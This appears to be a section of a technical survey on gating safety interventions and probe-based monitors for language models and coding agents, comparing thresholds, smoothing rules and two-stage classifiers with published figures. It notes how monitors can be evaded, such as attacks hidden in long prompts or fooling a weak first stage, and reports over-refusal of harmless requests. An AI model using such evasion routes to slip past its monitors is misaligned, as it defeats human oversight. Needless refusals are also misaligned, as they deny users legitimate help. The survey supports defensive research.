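On another set of 100 images, HALMES applied contrastive decoding at about 70% of steps, even though it was tuned to flag few normal stretches. About 37% of unaltered responses in this test contained an invented object. Even if the intervention ran at every step of those responses, it must also have run at more than half of the steps in the rest, assuming similar lengths. The gap and the cool-down counter may have kept it on, or the scores may have shifted between calibration and use.

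Hu and colleagues checked whether HALMES helped only because it intervened less than full-time contrastive decoding. They compared it with two rules that also intervened at 70% of steps but ignored the risk score, and averaged the results over five versions of contrastive decoding:

| When contrastive decoding ran | Responses with an invented object | Share of mentioned objects that were invented |
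|---|---|---|
| Never | 37.0% | 14.5% |
| Always | 36.4% | 13.1% |
| At random, 70% of steps | 36.9% | 14.6% |
| Seven steps on, three off | 36.5% | 14.7% |
| HALMES, about 70% of steps | 32.4% | 12.3% |

Neither of the blind rules helped, so the timing seems to matter. The differences are only a few points on 100 images, but larger tests partly support them. On 500 images from the MSCOCO dataset, HALMES beat full-time contrastive decoding in all ten combinations of two models and five versions, by 0.6 to 9.8 points. On AMBER, it reduced the rate in all five versions with one model but in only two with the other.

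The example of two stable spirals that became unstable together suggested that switching itself could do harm, and the blind rules also provide a rough test of this. Random switching at 70% changes mode at about 42% of steps, and the fixed cycle does so at 20%. Their results were almost the same, and neither was clearly worse than staying in one mode. This is mildly reassuring about flicker, but the results come from contrastive decoding, which changes only the choice of words. Steering also leaves altered values in the model's cache, so frequent switching could have more effect there.

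The thresholds would need recalibrating for each model. The detector trained on Qwen3-VL-8B flagged 13% of that model's normal stretches, while one trained on another model flagged 34% of them.

### Designs without a gap

Other systems decide when to intervene without two thresholds. Lee and colleagues' conditional activation steering (CAST) and Han and colleagues' SafeSwitch turn an intervention fully on. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues' DSAS, Fereidouni and colleagues' GAPS, and COBRAS, the optimal-bridge method, vary its strength. The table gives one model for each system. The benchmarks differ too much to rank the rows.

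| Design and model | What starts it | What ends it | Effect on harm | Cost on harmless input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAST, Qwen 1.5 Chat | Alignment with a "harmful" direction passes a threshold | End of the response | Refusals of harmful requests rise from 45.8% to 90.7% | Refusals of harmless requests rise from 0% to 2.2% |
| SafeSwitch, Llama 3.1 8B | Estimated risk above 0.5 after three tokens | End of the response | Compliance with harmful requests falls from 58.1% to 6.6% | Answers to harmless requests that look harmful fall from 73.5% to 62.5% |
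| DSAS, Qwen 2.5 7B | No threshold; strength follows the score | Fades as the score falls | Toxic output falls from 29.4% to 9.8% | Accuracy on a general knowledge test falls from 74.2% to 73.0% |
| DSAS with GAPS, Gemma 3 4B | As DSAS, plus a decision for each activation | Decided again at every token | Toxic output falls from 6.5% to 0.5% | Probability given to correct answers on that test falls from 0.586 to 0.569 |
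| COBRAS, Llama 3.1 8B | The prompt sets a maximum; strength varies by token | The maximum lasts for the whole response | Average toxicity score falls from 0.218 to 0.107 | Knowledge and mathematics scores stay close to normal when steering for truthfulness |

### Gates that stay on for the rest of the response

CAST works as a latch within each response. Lee and colleagues describe a gate that can respond to the prompt or to the text written so far, but *C-ΔΘ* (2026), which tests CAST against another method, reports that the official software checks the condition only while the model processes the prompt. That version therefore can't respond if danger first appears in the middle of an answer or if the model begins to recover from the steering by itself.

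CAST's 2.2-percentage-point rise in refusals of harmless requests looks small because the 500 harmless test requests were ordinary instructions. Few resembled the 450 harmful requests the way a question about medicine doses or a crime novel might. Even a rise that small would mean about 22,000 extra refusals in a million harmless conversations.

Lee and colleagues set the threshold to maximise F1, a measure that combines the share of triggers that are correct with the share of harmful cases caught. *PatchBench* (2026) and *C-ΔΘ* choose CAST's gate in the same way. This choice hides an assumption about costs:

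F1 = 2 × correct triggers / (harmful cases + all triggers)

Triggering on one more case that has probability p of being harmful adds, on average, 2p to the numerator of F1 and 1 to the denominator, so it raises F1 only if p is more than half the current F1. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues reached an F1 of about 0.73 when they fitted CAST to toxic text on two models. To maximize F1 at that level, the gate should trigger when the probability of harm is above about 0.36. By the earlier cost rule, this threshold treats a miss as only about 1.7 times as bad as a needless intervention. A team that considers misses 99 times as bad would need a much lower threshold, and would also have to correct the probability for how rare harm is in real traffic.

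SafeSwitch had a much larger side effect when Han and colleagues tested it on harmless requests that a model might mistake for harmful ones. The share of these requests that the model answered fell by between 9 and 23.5 percentage points across four models. On Llama 3.1 8B, the gated refusal layer achieved 92% of the reduction in compliance with harmful requests that a permanently active one did, but caused only 30% of the loss on the harmless ones.

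Part of the protection came from training the refusal layer on refusals to requests from the same two benchmarks used to test it. When Han and colleagues trained it on only one benchmark, Llama complied with 29.6% of harmful requests in the other, compared with 6.6% after training on both. When they swapped the benchmarks, compliance rose only from 7.6% to 8.9%.

SafeSwitch also shows why ending an intervention might need a different probe from starting it. Its probe for whether the request is harmful works best at the end of the prompt, and its accuracy dropped sharply after a few generated tokens. The probe that predicts whether the model will comply became more accurate over the same tokens. SafeSwitch combines an early reading from the harm probe with a later reading from the compliance probe. An exit rule that kept using the harm probe late in the answer would rely on it where it is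 least accurate, unless developers retrained it on generated text.

### Interventions of varying strength

Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues compared DSAS with CAST by raising the steering strength of each method as far as a fixed budget allowed. Perplexity could rise by at most 5%, and accuracy on the knowledge test could fall by at most 3%. They combined DSAS with three ways of steering:

| Model | No steering | CAST | DSAS, three versions |
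|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 25.5% | 11.5% | 4.0% to 11.8% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 18.5% | 14.1% | 2.3% to 3.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 29.4% | 11.1% | 9.8% to 13.8% |

The figures are the share of output that was toxic. DSAS was usually better, but on the largest model CAST beat two of the three DSAS versions. The comparison is weak evidence about the effect of grading itself, because CAST had a weak gate. If toxic and harmless examples were equally common, a gate that always fired would have an F1 of 0.67, and the fitted gates reached only 0.70 to 0.73. On Gemma the gate rarely fired, so CAST removed little toxicity and did little damage.

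Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues added more and more noise to the training data for DSAS's probe until the probe could no longer tell the two kinds of text apart. Its scores then stayed near 0.5, so the model received about half-strength steering on everything. The researchers regard this as a safe failure because the method reverts to ordinary steering. But in a product where nearly all conversations are harmless, it would alter every answer. A probe stuck near 0.5 would never trigger an on-off gate set at 0.7, which would leave harmless conversations unaffected but dangerous ones unprotected.

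Teams may also have to raise the overall strength to make up for scores below 1. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues often used twice the normal setting, which moves a harmless token with a score of 0.10 a fifth of the way to its steered value instead of a tenth. They also tried making the probe more sensitive by giving toxic examples more weight in training, but raising the overall strength gave a better trade-off.

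GAPS narrows the intervention to individual numbers in the activations. For each number, Fereidouni and colleagues fit one bell curve to its values in toxic text and another to its values in non-toxic text. At each token, they steer only the numbers whose values fit the toxic curve better, excluding any that don't reliably separate the two kinds of text. Each decision is a hard switch with no gap between the on and off thresholds, so steering may flicker on and off for a number near the point where its two curves cross. But because there are thousands of these small switches, the overall intervention changes fairly smoothly unless many of them flip together.

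*Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* combines a slow decision with a fast one. Its method, COBRAS, finds a way to move undesired activations onto desired ones that departs as little as possible from random motion. Before the answer begins, it compares the prompt with reference prompts and calculates

maximum strength = the smaller of 1 and (1 − r) / (1 − p)

Here r is the share of reference prompts that are more familiar than this one, with familiarity measured against the examples used to fit the steering. Steering weakens when r exceeds p. With p = 0.90, a prompt less familiar than 95% of the reference prompts gets half strength, and one less familiar than all of them gets no steering. This sets the maximum strength for the prompt. Within that limit, the strength at each token falls as the activations get closer to the desired direction.

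The gate therefore measures whether a prompt is familiar enough for the method to steer, not whether it is dangerous. This protects unrelated tasks such as mathematics well, but a dangerous request in unusual wording could look unfamiliar and switch the steering off. The gate can also weaken the intended effect. With a simpler version based on distance to the nearest undesired examples, four steering methods scored close to normal on unrelated tests but lost between 1.8 and 4.5 points on the truthfulness measure they were meant to improve.

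Activation capping measures how far the activations extend along a chosen direction and, if they exceed the upper limit of a normal range, moves them back to that limit. If the limit is 3.0 and four successive readings are 2.9, 3.1, 2.9 and 3.4, capping subtracts 0, 0.1, 0 and 0.4, while an on-off intervention with a fixed strength of 2 subtracts 0, 2, 0 and 2. Both act on the same tokens, but capping subtracts only the excess, so flicker around the limit has little effect.

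A team could set the limit using harmless text, for instance at a level that only 1% of harmless tokens exceed. Capping works best for properties with a recognisable normal range, such as how far a model has drifted from its usual character as an assistant. It does not prevent harm that occurs within that range. As with other steering towards a fixed target, the monitor has to read the score before the correction is applied.

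### Should the intervention be graded or on-off?

The main argument for grading is that it removes the jump at the threshold. With an on-off rule at 0.70, a change in the score from 0.69 to 0.71 takes the intervention from nothing to full strength, while with a graded rule the same change adds 2% of full strength. The main argument against it is that harmless text rarely scores exactly zero, so a graded rule applies a small intervention to almost all text.

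A ramp is a compromise between the two. It applies nothing below one score, full strength above another, and a proportional amount in between. The table compares four rules on the ten scores from the first example, and then on 1,000 harmless tokens that all score 0.10. The amount is measured in full-strength steps, and the movement is the sum of all changes in strength after the first step:

| Rule | Amount over ten steps | Movement of the strength | Amount over 1,000 harmless tokens |
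|---|---|---|---|
| On above 0.70 | 3 | 6 | 0 |
| On at 0.70, off below 0.50 | 7 | 2 | 0 |
| Ramp from 0.50 to 0.70 | 6.65 | 2 | 0 |
| Strength equal to the score | 6.26 | 0.66 | 100 |

The ramp does almost as well as the gap here, partly for a general reason. If the score moves by a total of V, a ramp of width w limits the total movement of the strength to V/w, which is nearly the same as the earlier limit on switches for a gap of that width. Unlike a gap, a ramp lets small fluctuations in the score change the strength. But it has already reduced the strength to 5% by the time the score falls to 0.51, whereas a gap may keep the intervention at full strength long after that.

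Suppose a graded rule applies a tenth of full strength to 1,000 harmless tokens, while an on-off rule has one false alarm that applies full strength to 20 of them. Which rule does more damage depends on how damage grows with strength. If damage is proportional to strength, the graded rule does five times as much. If damage grows with the square of the strength, the graded rule does half as much, because a tenth of full strength does a hundredth of the damage to each token. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues found that accuracy and fluency drop sharply at high strengths, which favours grading, but they didn't measure the curve at the very low strengths that most harmless text would receive.

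The benefit may also not be proportional to the steering strength. A model usually either refuses a request or answers it, so 60% of the steering needed for a refusal might produce a full answer in a slightly more cautious tone. If so, a graded rule would give too little protection when the monitor is unsure. This matters less for toxicity or tone, where a partial change is useful.

Fereidouni and colleagues provide a fairer comparison than the earlier one between DSAS and CAST, because both kinds of gate controlled the same steering vector at the same layer and under the same limits on lost capability. Their version of CAST also decides again at every token. They tested toxicity and the removal of a topic, such as football or churches, from the model's answers:

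| Test and model | Hard gate | Graded gate | Hard gate with GAPS | Graded gate with GAPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic output, Gemma 3 4B | 3.70% | 3.52% | 2.14% | 0.48% |
| Toxic output, Qwen 3 1.7B | 3.56% | 4.06% | 2.12% | 2.32% |
| Topic remaining, Gemma 3 4B | 64.7% | 68.0% | 49.5% | 53.1% |
| Topic remaining, Qwen 3 1.7B | 66.8% | 66.4% | 61.4% | 59.2% |

Without steering, the toxicity rates were 6.52% and 6.42%, and the topic scores were 100% by definition. The graded gate did better in two of the four comparisons and the hard gate in the other two, both with and without GAPS. Adding GAPS improved every result, so choosing which activations to change made a more consistent difference than choosing between a hard and a graded gate. Small differences between the gates mean little because they used different detectors and each figure is the best result from a range of strengths.

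A team choosing between the two could run its own harmless conversations at a tenth, a quarter, half and full strength, and measure how much quality drops at each level. It could then run dangerous requests at the same strengths and measure how much harm remains. If low strengths barely reduce quality and still prevent some harm, grading is the better choice. If low strengths spoil answers, or the intervention prevents no harm until it is nearly at full strength, the team should use a switch with a gap or a steep ramp.

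## Experiments on smoothing probe scores over long texts

A gap or a ramp depends on the probe's score, and the probe produces a new score at every token. Most probe studies test ways of combining these scores into one verdict on a prompt or an exchange, and measure how often the verdict is right. They rarely measure how an intervention would switch on and off. They still help with choosing an entry rule, because several of them base the verdict on the highest smoothed score in the text. This is equivalent to an alarm that turns on when the smoothed score first crosses the threshold and then stays on.

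In *Monitoring the Internal Monologue*, Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk and colleagues (2026) studied seven models that write out their reasoning before answering. They used probes to predict from each token whether the final answer would be harmful. When the probe read one token at a time, its unsmoothed score moved by 0.26 on average between neighbouring tokens. The two thresholds in the ten-score example were only 0.20 apart, so scores like these could often cross both in one step.

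Combining tokens also made classification much better. The average AUROC over 28 combinations of model and training data was 0.720 for a probe that read only the last token, 0.913 for one that averaged over the tokens and 0.925 for one that took a maximum. Averaging and taking a maximum performed similarly here, but the choice matters a great deal when only a small share of a long text is dangerous.

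### Why averages fail on long inputs

McKenzie and colleagues compared six ways of combining token scores on fairly short texts. The three best were the plain mean and two weighted averages. One gives more weight to tokens with higher scores, and the other, called an attention probe, learns separately which tokens to weight. Using only the last token's score did worst. Taking the highest score, or the highest 40-token average, worked well only on one set of medical dialogues. They suggest that whether a text is high-stakes often depends on all of its context. They also found that a request for instructions on harassing people scored lower when it followed a request for a three-day itinerary in Barcelona.

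In 2025, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, isolated the effect of the combining rule. They trained a probe to recognise prompts seeking help with biological weapons, and then used the same kind of training with two rules. One took the mean over the whole prompt. The other took the highest value of an EMA that gave half its weight to the newest token. They compared both with dedicated classifiers of several sizes:

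| Monitor | Approximate cost, as a share of the main model | Performance |
|---|---|---|
| Probe, mean over the prompt | 0.1% | Worse than a classifier costing 0.6% |
| Probe, highest EMA | 0.1% | Between classifiers costing 2% and 9% |
| Probe on a question added after the prompt | 3% | Similar to the highest EMA |
| Main model with its last layer retrained | 4.25% | Similar to a classifier costing 25% |

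The compute figures for the probes and the retrained layer are partly illustrative, because Anthropic keeps the size of its models secret. The ranking of the two probes listed at 0.1% is still informative, since they differ only in how they combine the tokens.

Kramár and colleagues tested much longer prompts. They trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks and used only short prompts to train most of them, because adding long ones made training 22 times as expensive. For the long test prompts, they put a harmful or harmless request before, after or among the contents of several software repositories. The long prompts with harmless requests averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

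| How the monitor combines tokens | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Short harmless prompts flagged | Long harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 13.69% | 99.13% | 1.05% | 0.5% |
| Attention | 9.98% | 87.88% | 0.3% | 0% |
| Highest EMA | 11.37% | 1.73% | 1.01% | 13.55% |
| MultiMax | 15.31% | 0.4% | 0.3% | 7.76% |
| Highest rolling mean, with attention | 8.58% | 3.03% | 0.7% | 1.23% |
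| Attention, trained on long prompts too | 9.40% | 1.34% | 0.6% | 1.17% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash reading the prompt | 8.58% | 6.06% | 0.3% | 0.7% |

The mean misses attacks in long prompts because ordinary tokens dilute the dangerous ones. Suppose 50 dangerous tokens each have a weighted sum of 6, the rest each have −2, and the threshold is 0. In a prompt of 100 tokens, the mean is 2, which triggers the alarm. In a prompt of 900,000 tokens, it is −1.9996, almost the same as the −2 it would be without the dangerous tokens.

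Attention delays this problem but does not remove it. If the probe gives a dangerous token about 3,000 times the weight of an ordinary one, that token gets 75% of the total weight in a text of 1,000 tokens but only 0.3% in a text of 900,000.

A maximum has the opposite weakness, because the chance of a false alarm grows with every extra reading. Even if each harmless token independently has only a one-in-a-million chance of triggering a false alarm, a harmless prompt of 900,000 tokens will trigger at least one 59% of the time. An EMA that gives half its weight to the newest token behaves roughly like a three-token average, so taking its maximum has much the same problem.

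Kramár and colleagues' MultiMax probe has several heads, each of which scores tokens for a different pattern. The probe adds up the highest token score from each head, so ordinary tokens can't dilute the result. But the sum also includes noise from every head. A version with 20 heads missed no long attacks but flagged 82% of the long harmless prompts.

Their preferred design computes an attention-weighted average over each window of ten tokens and uses the highest one. Ordinary text elsewhere in the prompt therefore can't dilute a dangerous passage, and a single odd token is usually averaged with nine others that can offset it. The design came close to the probe trained on long prompts and took a fraction of the compute to train. The miss rates in the table fit a test of 231 long attacks, so it missed seven and the highest EMA missed four. The two differed far more in false alarms, with rates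 of 1.23% for the preferred design and 13.55% for the highest EMA on 812 harmless prompts.

Kramár and colleagues chose each threshold using data without long prompts. Raising the threshold for longer texts might reduce the false alarms caused by taking the maximum score, but it would also make a brief attack easier to hide in a very long prompt.

### When harmless text is full of dangerous words

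Averaging probe scores over ten tokens doesn't help prevent false alarms when all ten come from a harmless passage about a toxin, because a biology student and a would-be attacker use many of the same words.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, built smoothing into the training of Anthropic's probe. They averaged its weighted sums over a sliding window of 16 tokens so that it would learn to predict harm only from a consistent signal. They also gave more weight in training to the windows that looked most harmful, because the labels apply to whole exchanges. If two exchanges share a harmless opening and only one turns harmful, ordinary training pushes the opening's score towards 0.5. A monitor with thresholds near 0.5 would then be most likely to switch on and off repeatedly on harmless text.

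On about 7,000 exchanges from people trying to break Anthropic's safeguards, the probe missed the fewest attacks when trained with both changes and the most when trained with neither. At run time, the system uses an exponential moving average instead of the sliding window to save memory, though Cunningham, Wei and colleagues didn't test this average in training. The probe also flagged more harmless scientific requests than their separate classifiers did.

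He, Sel and colleagues (2026), in *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, examine this weakness in probes for chemical and biological weapons. In one example, a novelist asks whether "Neo-Ebola" is too close to the name of a real disease, and the earlier probe flags the request. He and colleagues attribute such errors to training that rewards a few very high scores. They change the training in two ways:

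- The probe's verdict on a training example is the average of its eight highest-scoring 16-token windows.
- In harmless examples, training penalises variation among the windows that look suspicious, which discourages isolated spikes.

Neither change adds work at run time, when the monitor is still a linear probe with an EMA. The main measure is roughly the average share of harmful exchanges caught as the false-positive rate per exchange varies from 0.1% to 10% on a logarithmic scale. With Llama 3.1 8B on two biology test sets, it rose from 65.4% to 78.8% with the first change alone and to 82.2% with both. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the share of harmful exchanges caught rose by 35.55%, which appears to mean percentage points. The main measure rose by only about two to three points in chemistry and about one point or less on McKenzie and colleagues' high-stakes texts.

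Most of the improvement in biology came from the harder of the two test sets, which contains harmful and harmless conversations about biology. With Qwen3 8B, the measure rose from about 35% to 66.9% on this set, and from 86.7% to 94.1% on a mixture of attacks and ordinary chats. A team that tests a probe only against ordinary chats could therefore badly underestimate how often the probe will interrupt biologists.

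He and colleagues also tested a version of Kramár and colleagues' rolling-mean probe. With Llama, it scored 93.4% on the mixture but only 19.6% on the biology conversations, probably because one technical phrase can determine its output. The same design had worked best for detecting a brief attack in a million tokens of code, but the two studies used different models, subjects and training data, which may also contribute to the contrast.

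He and colleagues argue that their method improves results because averaging eight windows requires several pieces of evidence. This explanation is less certain than the improvement, because a new window begins at every token and neighbouring windows share 15 of their 16 tokens. One extreme token is part of 16 windows and could raise all eight that the rule averages. A rule that required windows with no shared tokens would test the explanation directly.

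A slower EMA also helped. When He and colleagues tested weights of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 for the newest token, performance fell with each increase. A weight of 0.1 behaves roughly like a 19-token average, and since it was the lowest they tried, an even lower weight might do better. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues had found 0.5 best in preliminary experiments on prompts. The weight should therefore be tuned on text similar to what the monitor will process, using the exact probe that will be deployed.

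Averaging removes errors that change from token to token, but some errors persist. In a long professional discussion full of technical terms, for example, the score can stay high for hundreds of tokens. Every probe also did worse than on the main tests when given 448 harmless prompts, such as crossword clues and requests to correct typos, that contained dangerous terms. A fine-tuned language model did worse on these prompts too. Most probes also flagged a player's questions about a game that simulates the spread of a disease.

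### Confirming an alarm before acting on it

A second monitor that reads the text itself can correct some of these errors. In Cunningham, Wei and colleagues' final system, the probe scores every exchange and sends those above its threshold to a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5. The final verdict is based on a weighted sum of the probe's score (55%) and the classifier's (45%). They ran the system on Claude Sonnet 4.5's real traffic throughout December 2025 in shadow mode, scoring the traffic without acting on the results. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, and the full system would have refused 0.05%.

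Out of a million requests, that is about 55,000 second checks and 500 refusals. The second stage cleared more than 99% of what the probe sent it. If the probe alone had to keep refusals to 0.05%, it would need a much higher threshold and would miss more attacks. With a second stage, a false alarm from the probe only adds some computation. Flicker in the probe's score would also matter less, since it would cause extra checks instead of visible changes in the answer.

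The 0.05% is the share of all requests refused, so it includes any correct refusals and isn't strictly a false-positive rate. It is also slightly higher than for two earlier systems:

| Anthropic system | Relative cost | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for the prompt and the answer | 100% | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads the whole exchange | 150% | 0.038% |
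| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 3.5% | 0.050% |

The main benefit was therefore a system that used about one-fortieth of the compute of the single classifier and refused few requests. Its resistance to attack looks at least as good, but the evidence is limited. Testers found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the oldest system. If the rate were the same for both systems, testers would have had about a 12% chance of finding one or none in the new one.

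Cunningham, Peng and colleagues give the cost of two stages as

total cost = cost of the first stage + f × cost of the second stage

where f is the share of harmless cases that the first stage passes on. If the probe costs 0.1% of the main model, the second stage costs as much as the main model, and f is 5.5%, the total is 5.6%. Lowering the first threshold until f is 20% would raise the total to 20.1%. In their tests, two stages cut costs more than tenfold without much loss of performance.

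The catch rates multiply as well. If the probe catches 98% of attacks and the second stage catches 95% of those, the system catches about 93%. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues warn that an attacker only needs to get the weaker first stage to classify a prompt as harmless, because the stronger second stage will then never check it.

Kramár and colleagues apply two thresholds to the probe score. A prompt scoring below the lower one counts as harmless, a prompt scoring above the upper one counts as an attack, and Gemini 2.5 Flash decides the cases in between. This combination had a lower weighted error than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, although the error bars are wide. The paper gives the share of prompts sent to Flash as about 8% in one place and about 3% in another.

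When a score falls between these two thresholds, the system queries another model, whereas a system with hysteresis would keep its current mode. A system could do both by keeping its current mode until the other model returns a result.

Which cases count as uncertain has to depend on how rare dangerous conversations are. McKenzie and colleagues send the cases closest to the median probe score to a language model. A fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter model did as well when it read 40% of the cases as when it read them all. But half of their test cases were high-stakes, so the median fell between the high-stakes cases and the rest. If only one conversation in 10,000 were dangerous, the median would fall among ordinary conversations, and the language model would be checking those. In real traffic, the cases to check are those with scores near the entry threshold.

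### Matching the smoothing to the danger

The rules can be compared on four invented texts of 10,000 tokens. In the first three, every token scores 0.10 except for the passage described. The last text is harmless, but technical terms keep its score at 0.75 throughout. The table gives the highest smoothed score, or the final average in the last row, and the entry threshold is 0.70:

| Smoothing | One odd harmless token at 0.95 | Ten dangerous tokens at 0.95 | 300 dangerous tokens at 0.75 | Harmless technical discussion |
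|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| EMA, newest token weighted 0.5 | 0.53 | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| EMA, newest token weighted 0.1 | 0.19 | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Rolling mean of ten tokens | 0.19 | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Mean of the whole text | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.75 |

A short rolling mean works best for a brief dangerous passage, which agrees with Kramár and colleagues' results. The slow EMA isn't triggered by the odd token, but it also misses the ten dangerous tokens. The mean of the whole text handles the odd token correctly, but it misses both dangerous passages and flags the harmless discussion.

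Detecting danger that builds slowly requires combining scores over a longer stretch of text. In Chrabąszcz and colleagues' tests, predictions of a harmful answer improved as the probe processed more of the reasoning, up to about 1,000 tokens. If scores rise only to 0.60, none of the rules in the table will reach the 0.70 threshold, and the system needs a lower threshold or a CUSUM alongside the short window.

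No row gives the right result for the technical discussion. It scores the same as the 300 dangerous tokens and lasts longer, so any rule that waits for more evidence will eventually flag it. Better training reduces these errors, and a second stage that can assess the subject matter can catch some of the rest.

Smoothing also determines how soon an intervention can end, which none of these studies measured. Suppose the score has been 0.75 for 1,000 tokens, then drops to 0.10, and the exit threshold is 0.50. The fast EMA falls below the threshold after one token, the ten-token mean after four and the slow EMA after five. The mean of the whole text takes about 625 tokens, or 6,250 if the score had been 0.75 for 10,000 tokens, and a running maximum never falls below the threshold.

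Chrabąszcz and colleagues' maximum is a special case because it applies to features inside the probe, some of which lower the harm score. Suppose the weighted sum is 3a − 2b − 1, where a is the highest value so far of a danger feature and b is that of a reassurance feature. With a = 1 and b = 0, the score is 0.88. Since a stays at 1 after the danger passes, the score falls only if the text becomes reassuring. If b rises to 1, the score drops to 0.50. If the text just changes subject, the score stays at 0.88 and the intervention would continue.

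Their results do suggest that a falling score is informative. When a model was going to answer safely, the score typically dropped as the model began to reason. Of the measures they computed from the score's path, the final value and its ratio to the peak were among the best predictors of harm. In the 34 of 112 tests where the probe's final score had an AUROC below 0.70, a classifier using the whole path raised AUROC by 0.217 on average. But nobody was steering these models, and an intervention could make the score fall for other reasons.

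The way developers train these probes may also delay the exit. When a label covers a whole exchange, training penalises high scores only in exchanges that are harmless throughout. In a harmful exchange, training does not penalise a score that stays high after the conversation has moved on, so the probe may learn to detect that something dangerous came up earlier. To measure this, researchers would need texts labelled to show where the danger begins and ends. They could then count how many tokens too early or too late each rule returns to normal.

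## Experiments with monitors on long agent and robot tasks

An agent that repairs software may take dozens of actions, and the pauses between them can range from a second to ten minutes. *Bistable by Construction* examines how these pauses affect an alarm based on a "frustration" score, which models how frustrated a human developer would be at that point. The monitor doesn't read activations. It uses eight fixed rules to add to the score after events such as errors in the agent's work. The results are therefore more relevant to accumulating and thresholding a score than to probes.

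### A score that fades by the clock

The frustration score runs from 0 to 1 and fades towards a resting level of 0.10 with a half-life of 150 seconds, so a score of 0.70 falls to 0.40 after 150 seconds without new events. Manvendra Modgil, the paper's author, replayed the records of 20 coding runs, each 25 to 59 actions long, with a fixed pause between actions. He varied only the length of the pause, from 0 to 600 seconds.

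He compared the level alarm and the rising alarm described earlier. The level alarm fires at every action while the score is at least 0.7. The rising alarm fires when the score rises through 0.7, and it cannot fire again until the score has dropped below 0.5 and five actions have passed.

| Pause between actions | Runs that reached 0.7 | Runs that then stayed there for at least 90% of actions | Level alarms per run (median) | Rising alarms per run (range) |
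|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 second | 20 | 20 | 18 | 1 |
| 5 seconds | 19 | 17 | 16 | 0–2 |
| 15 seconds | 14 | 2 | 4 | 0–2 |
| 30 seconds | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0–1 |
| 60 seconds | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0–1 |
| 150 seconds or more | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The same agent behaviour therefore produces a constant alarm in a fast loop and no alarm at all in a slow one. To stay at 0.70, the score has to gain as much from each action as it loses in each pause, and the loss is

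0.60 × (1 − 2^(−pause/150))

This is 0.003 for a pause of one second, 0.040 for 15 seconds and 0.145 for a minute. The events in these runs added between 0.015 and 0.036 per action on average, so the break-even pause should be roughly 6 to 13 seconds. This prediction has the right order of magnitude, but it fell within the observed range for only 8 of the 20 runs, because events come in bursts.

Modgil also timed five live runs of a small model, gpt-5.4-mini. The median gap between actions was 1.53 seconds and the longest was about 16 seconds, so this agent was in the constant-alarm range. An agent that waits for a person to approve each action could easily be in the silent range, though he didn't measure one.

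### Counting steps instead of seconds

To check that the frustration model wasn't causing the result, Modgil built two simpler monitors whose only input was whether each action produced an error. The first added 0.15 to its score for each error, and the score decayed with elapsed time. It gave the same result, with a constant alarm in all 20 runs when there was no pause and no alarm at pauses of a minute or more. The second was a CUSUM that subtracted 0.10 per action, regardless of how long the action took. Its alarms were identical at every pause length.

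The CUSUM was still a poor alarm because it fired at every action while its total was high, typically about 26 times per run. The rising alarm avoids the flood of alarms at short pauses, but it fires as rarely as the level alarm at long ones. Counting steps and firing only on a rise would address both problems, but Modgil didn't test them together.

Whether the score should fall with each step or with each second depends on why the danger decreases. A ten-minute wait for a test suite or a reviewer is no evidence that the agent has recovered, so the score shouldn't fall during it. Lowering the score with elapsed time makes sense if the danger itself expires, as with a temporary permission. The moving averages used with probes usually count tokens, so a slow server doesn't change them.

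*Learn then Bet* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a more recent monitor for coding agents that also counts steps. It learns a set of warning patterns, such as a repeated action whose tool call fails, and checks for them at every step. The monitor keeps a running evidence score, which it multiplies by a factor above 1 when a warning appears and by a factor below 1 when none does. If warnings appear on 20% of steps in runs that need no help, the factors could be 1.67 and 0.83, which average out to 1 at that rate. With a limit of 20, six warnings in a row would trigger the intervention.

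In a test on an 8-billion-parameter model, stopping runs this way saved 34% of tokens, and the share of submitted solutions that were correct rose from 18.3% to 21.6%. The false-positive rate was 13.6% per run. That might be acceptable for saving computation, but it is very high for an intervention that users would notice.

### Acting while a score is high or when it rises

Like the two-threshold rule in the ten-score example, the rising alarm uses a gap between two thresholds. That rule kept the intervention on for seven steps, but a rising alarm with the same thresholds would fire only once, at step 2.

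An alarm that fires only when the score rises past a threshold suits an intervention that is over at once, such as notifying someone or running a check. It doesn't suit steering, which protects only the tokens it acts on. It can also miss a second danger. If the threshold is 0.7 and an agent's score passes it at action 15 and stays high, the alarm won't fire again when the agent is about to delete a database at action 40.

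Triggering an alarm only when the score rises also does not solve the problem of a score that never comes down. In the replays with pauses of a second or less, an intervention with an exit threshold of 0.5 would have started partway through each run and, in most cases, continued to the end. If the monitor only sent notifications, a user would see one alarm and might think it was working well, but if it triggered steering, the user would have the altered model for the rest of the task.

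Flicker was rare in these tests. When Modgil replayed the runs with the pauses from his live sessions, the score crossed 0.7 only once per run in 19 of the 20 runs. When he stretched the same pauses to bring each run near its tipping point, the score crossed 0.7 two to four times in nine runs.

### Errors in the frustration studies

Modgil's first paper on this monitor, *The Saturation Trap and the Subjectivity of Intervention Timing* (2026), found the constant alarm in five runs and attributed this to agents accumulating frustration faster than it fades. An audit then revealed that the software had set the time between actions to zero, so the score had never faded. This mistake prompted the experiment with different pauses.

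According to a later correction, none of the eight rules can lower the score. They produced 765 signals across the 20 runs, none of them downward, although a simple word search found language suggesting recovery on 43 of 714 steps. The score could fall only by fading, so the monitor's design guaranteed that it would show no recovery, whatever the agents did. A monitor that registers only signs of danger provides little basis for ending an intervention.

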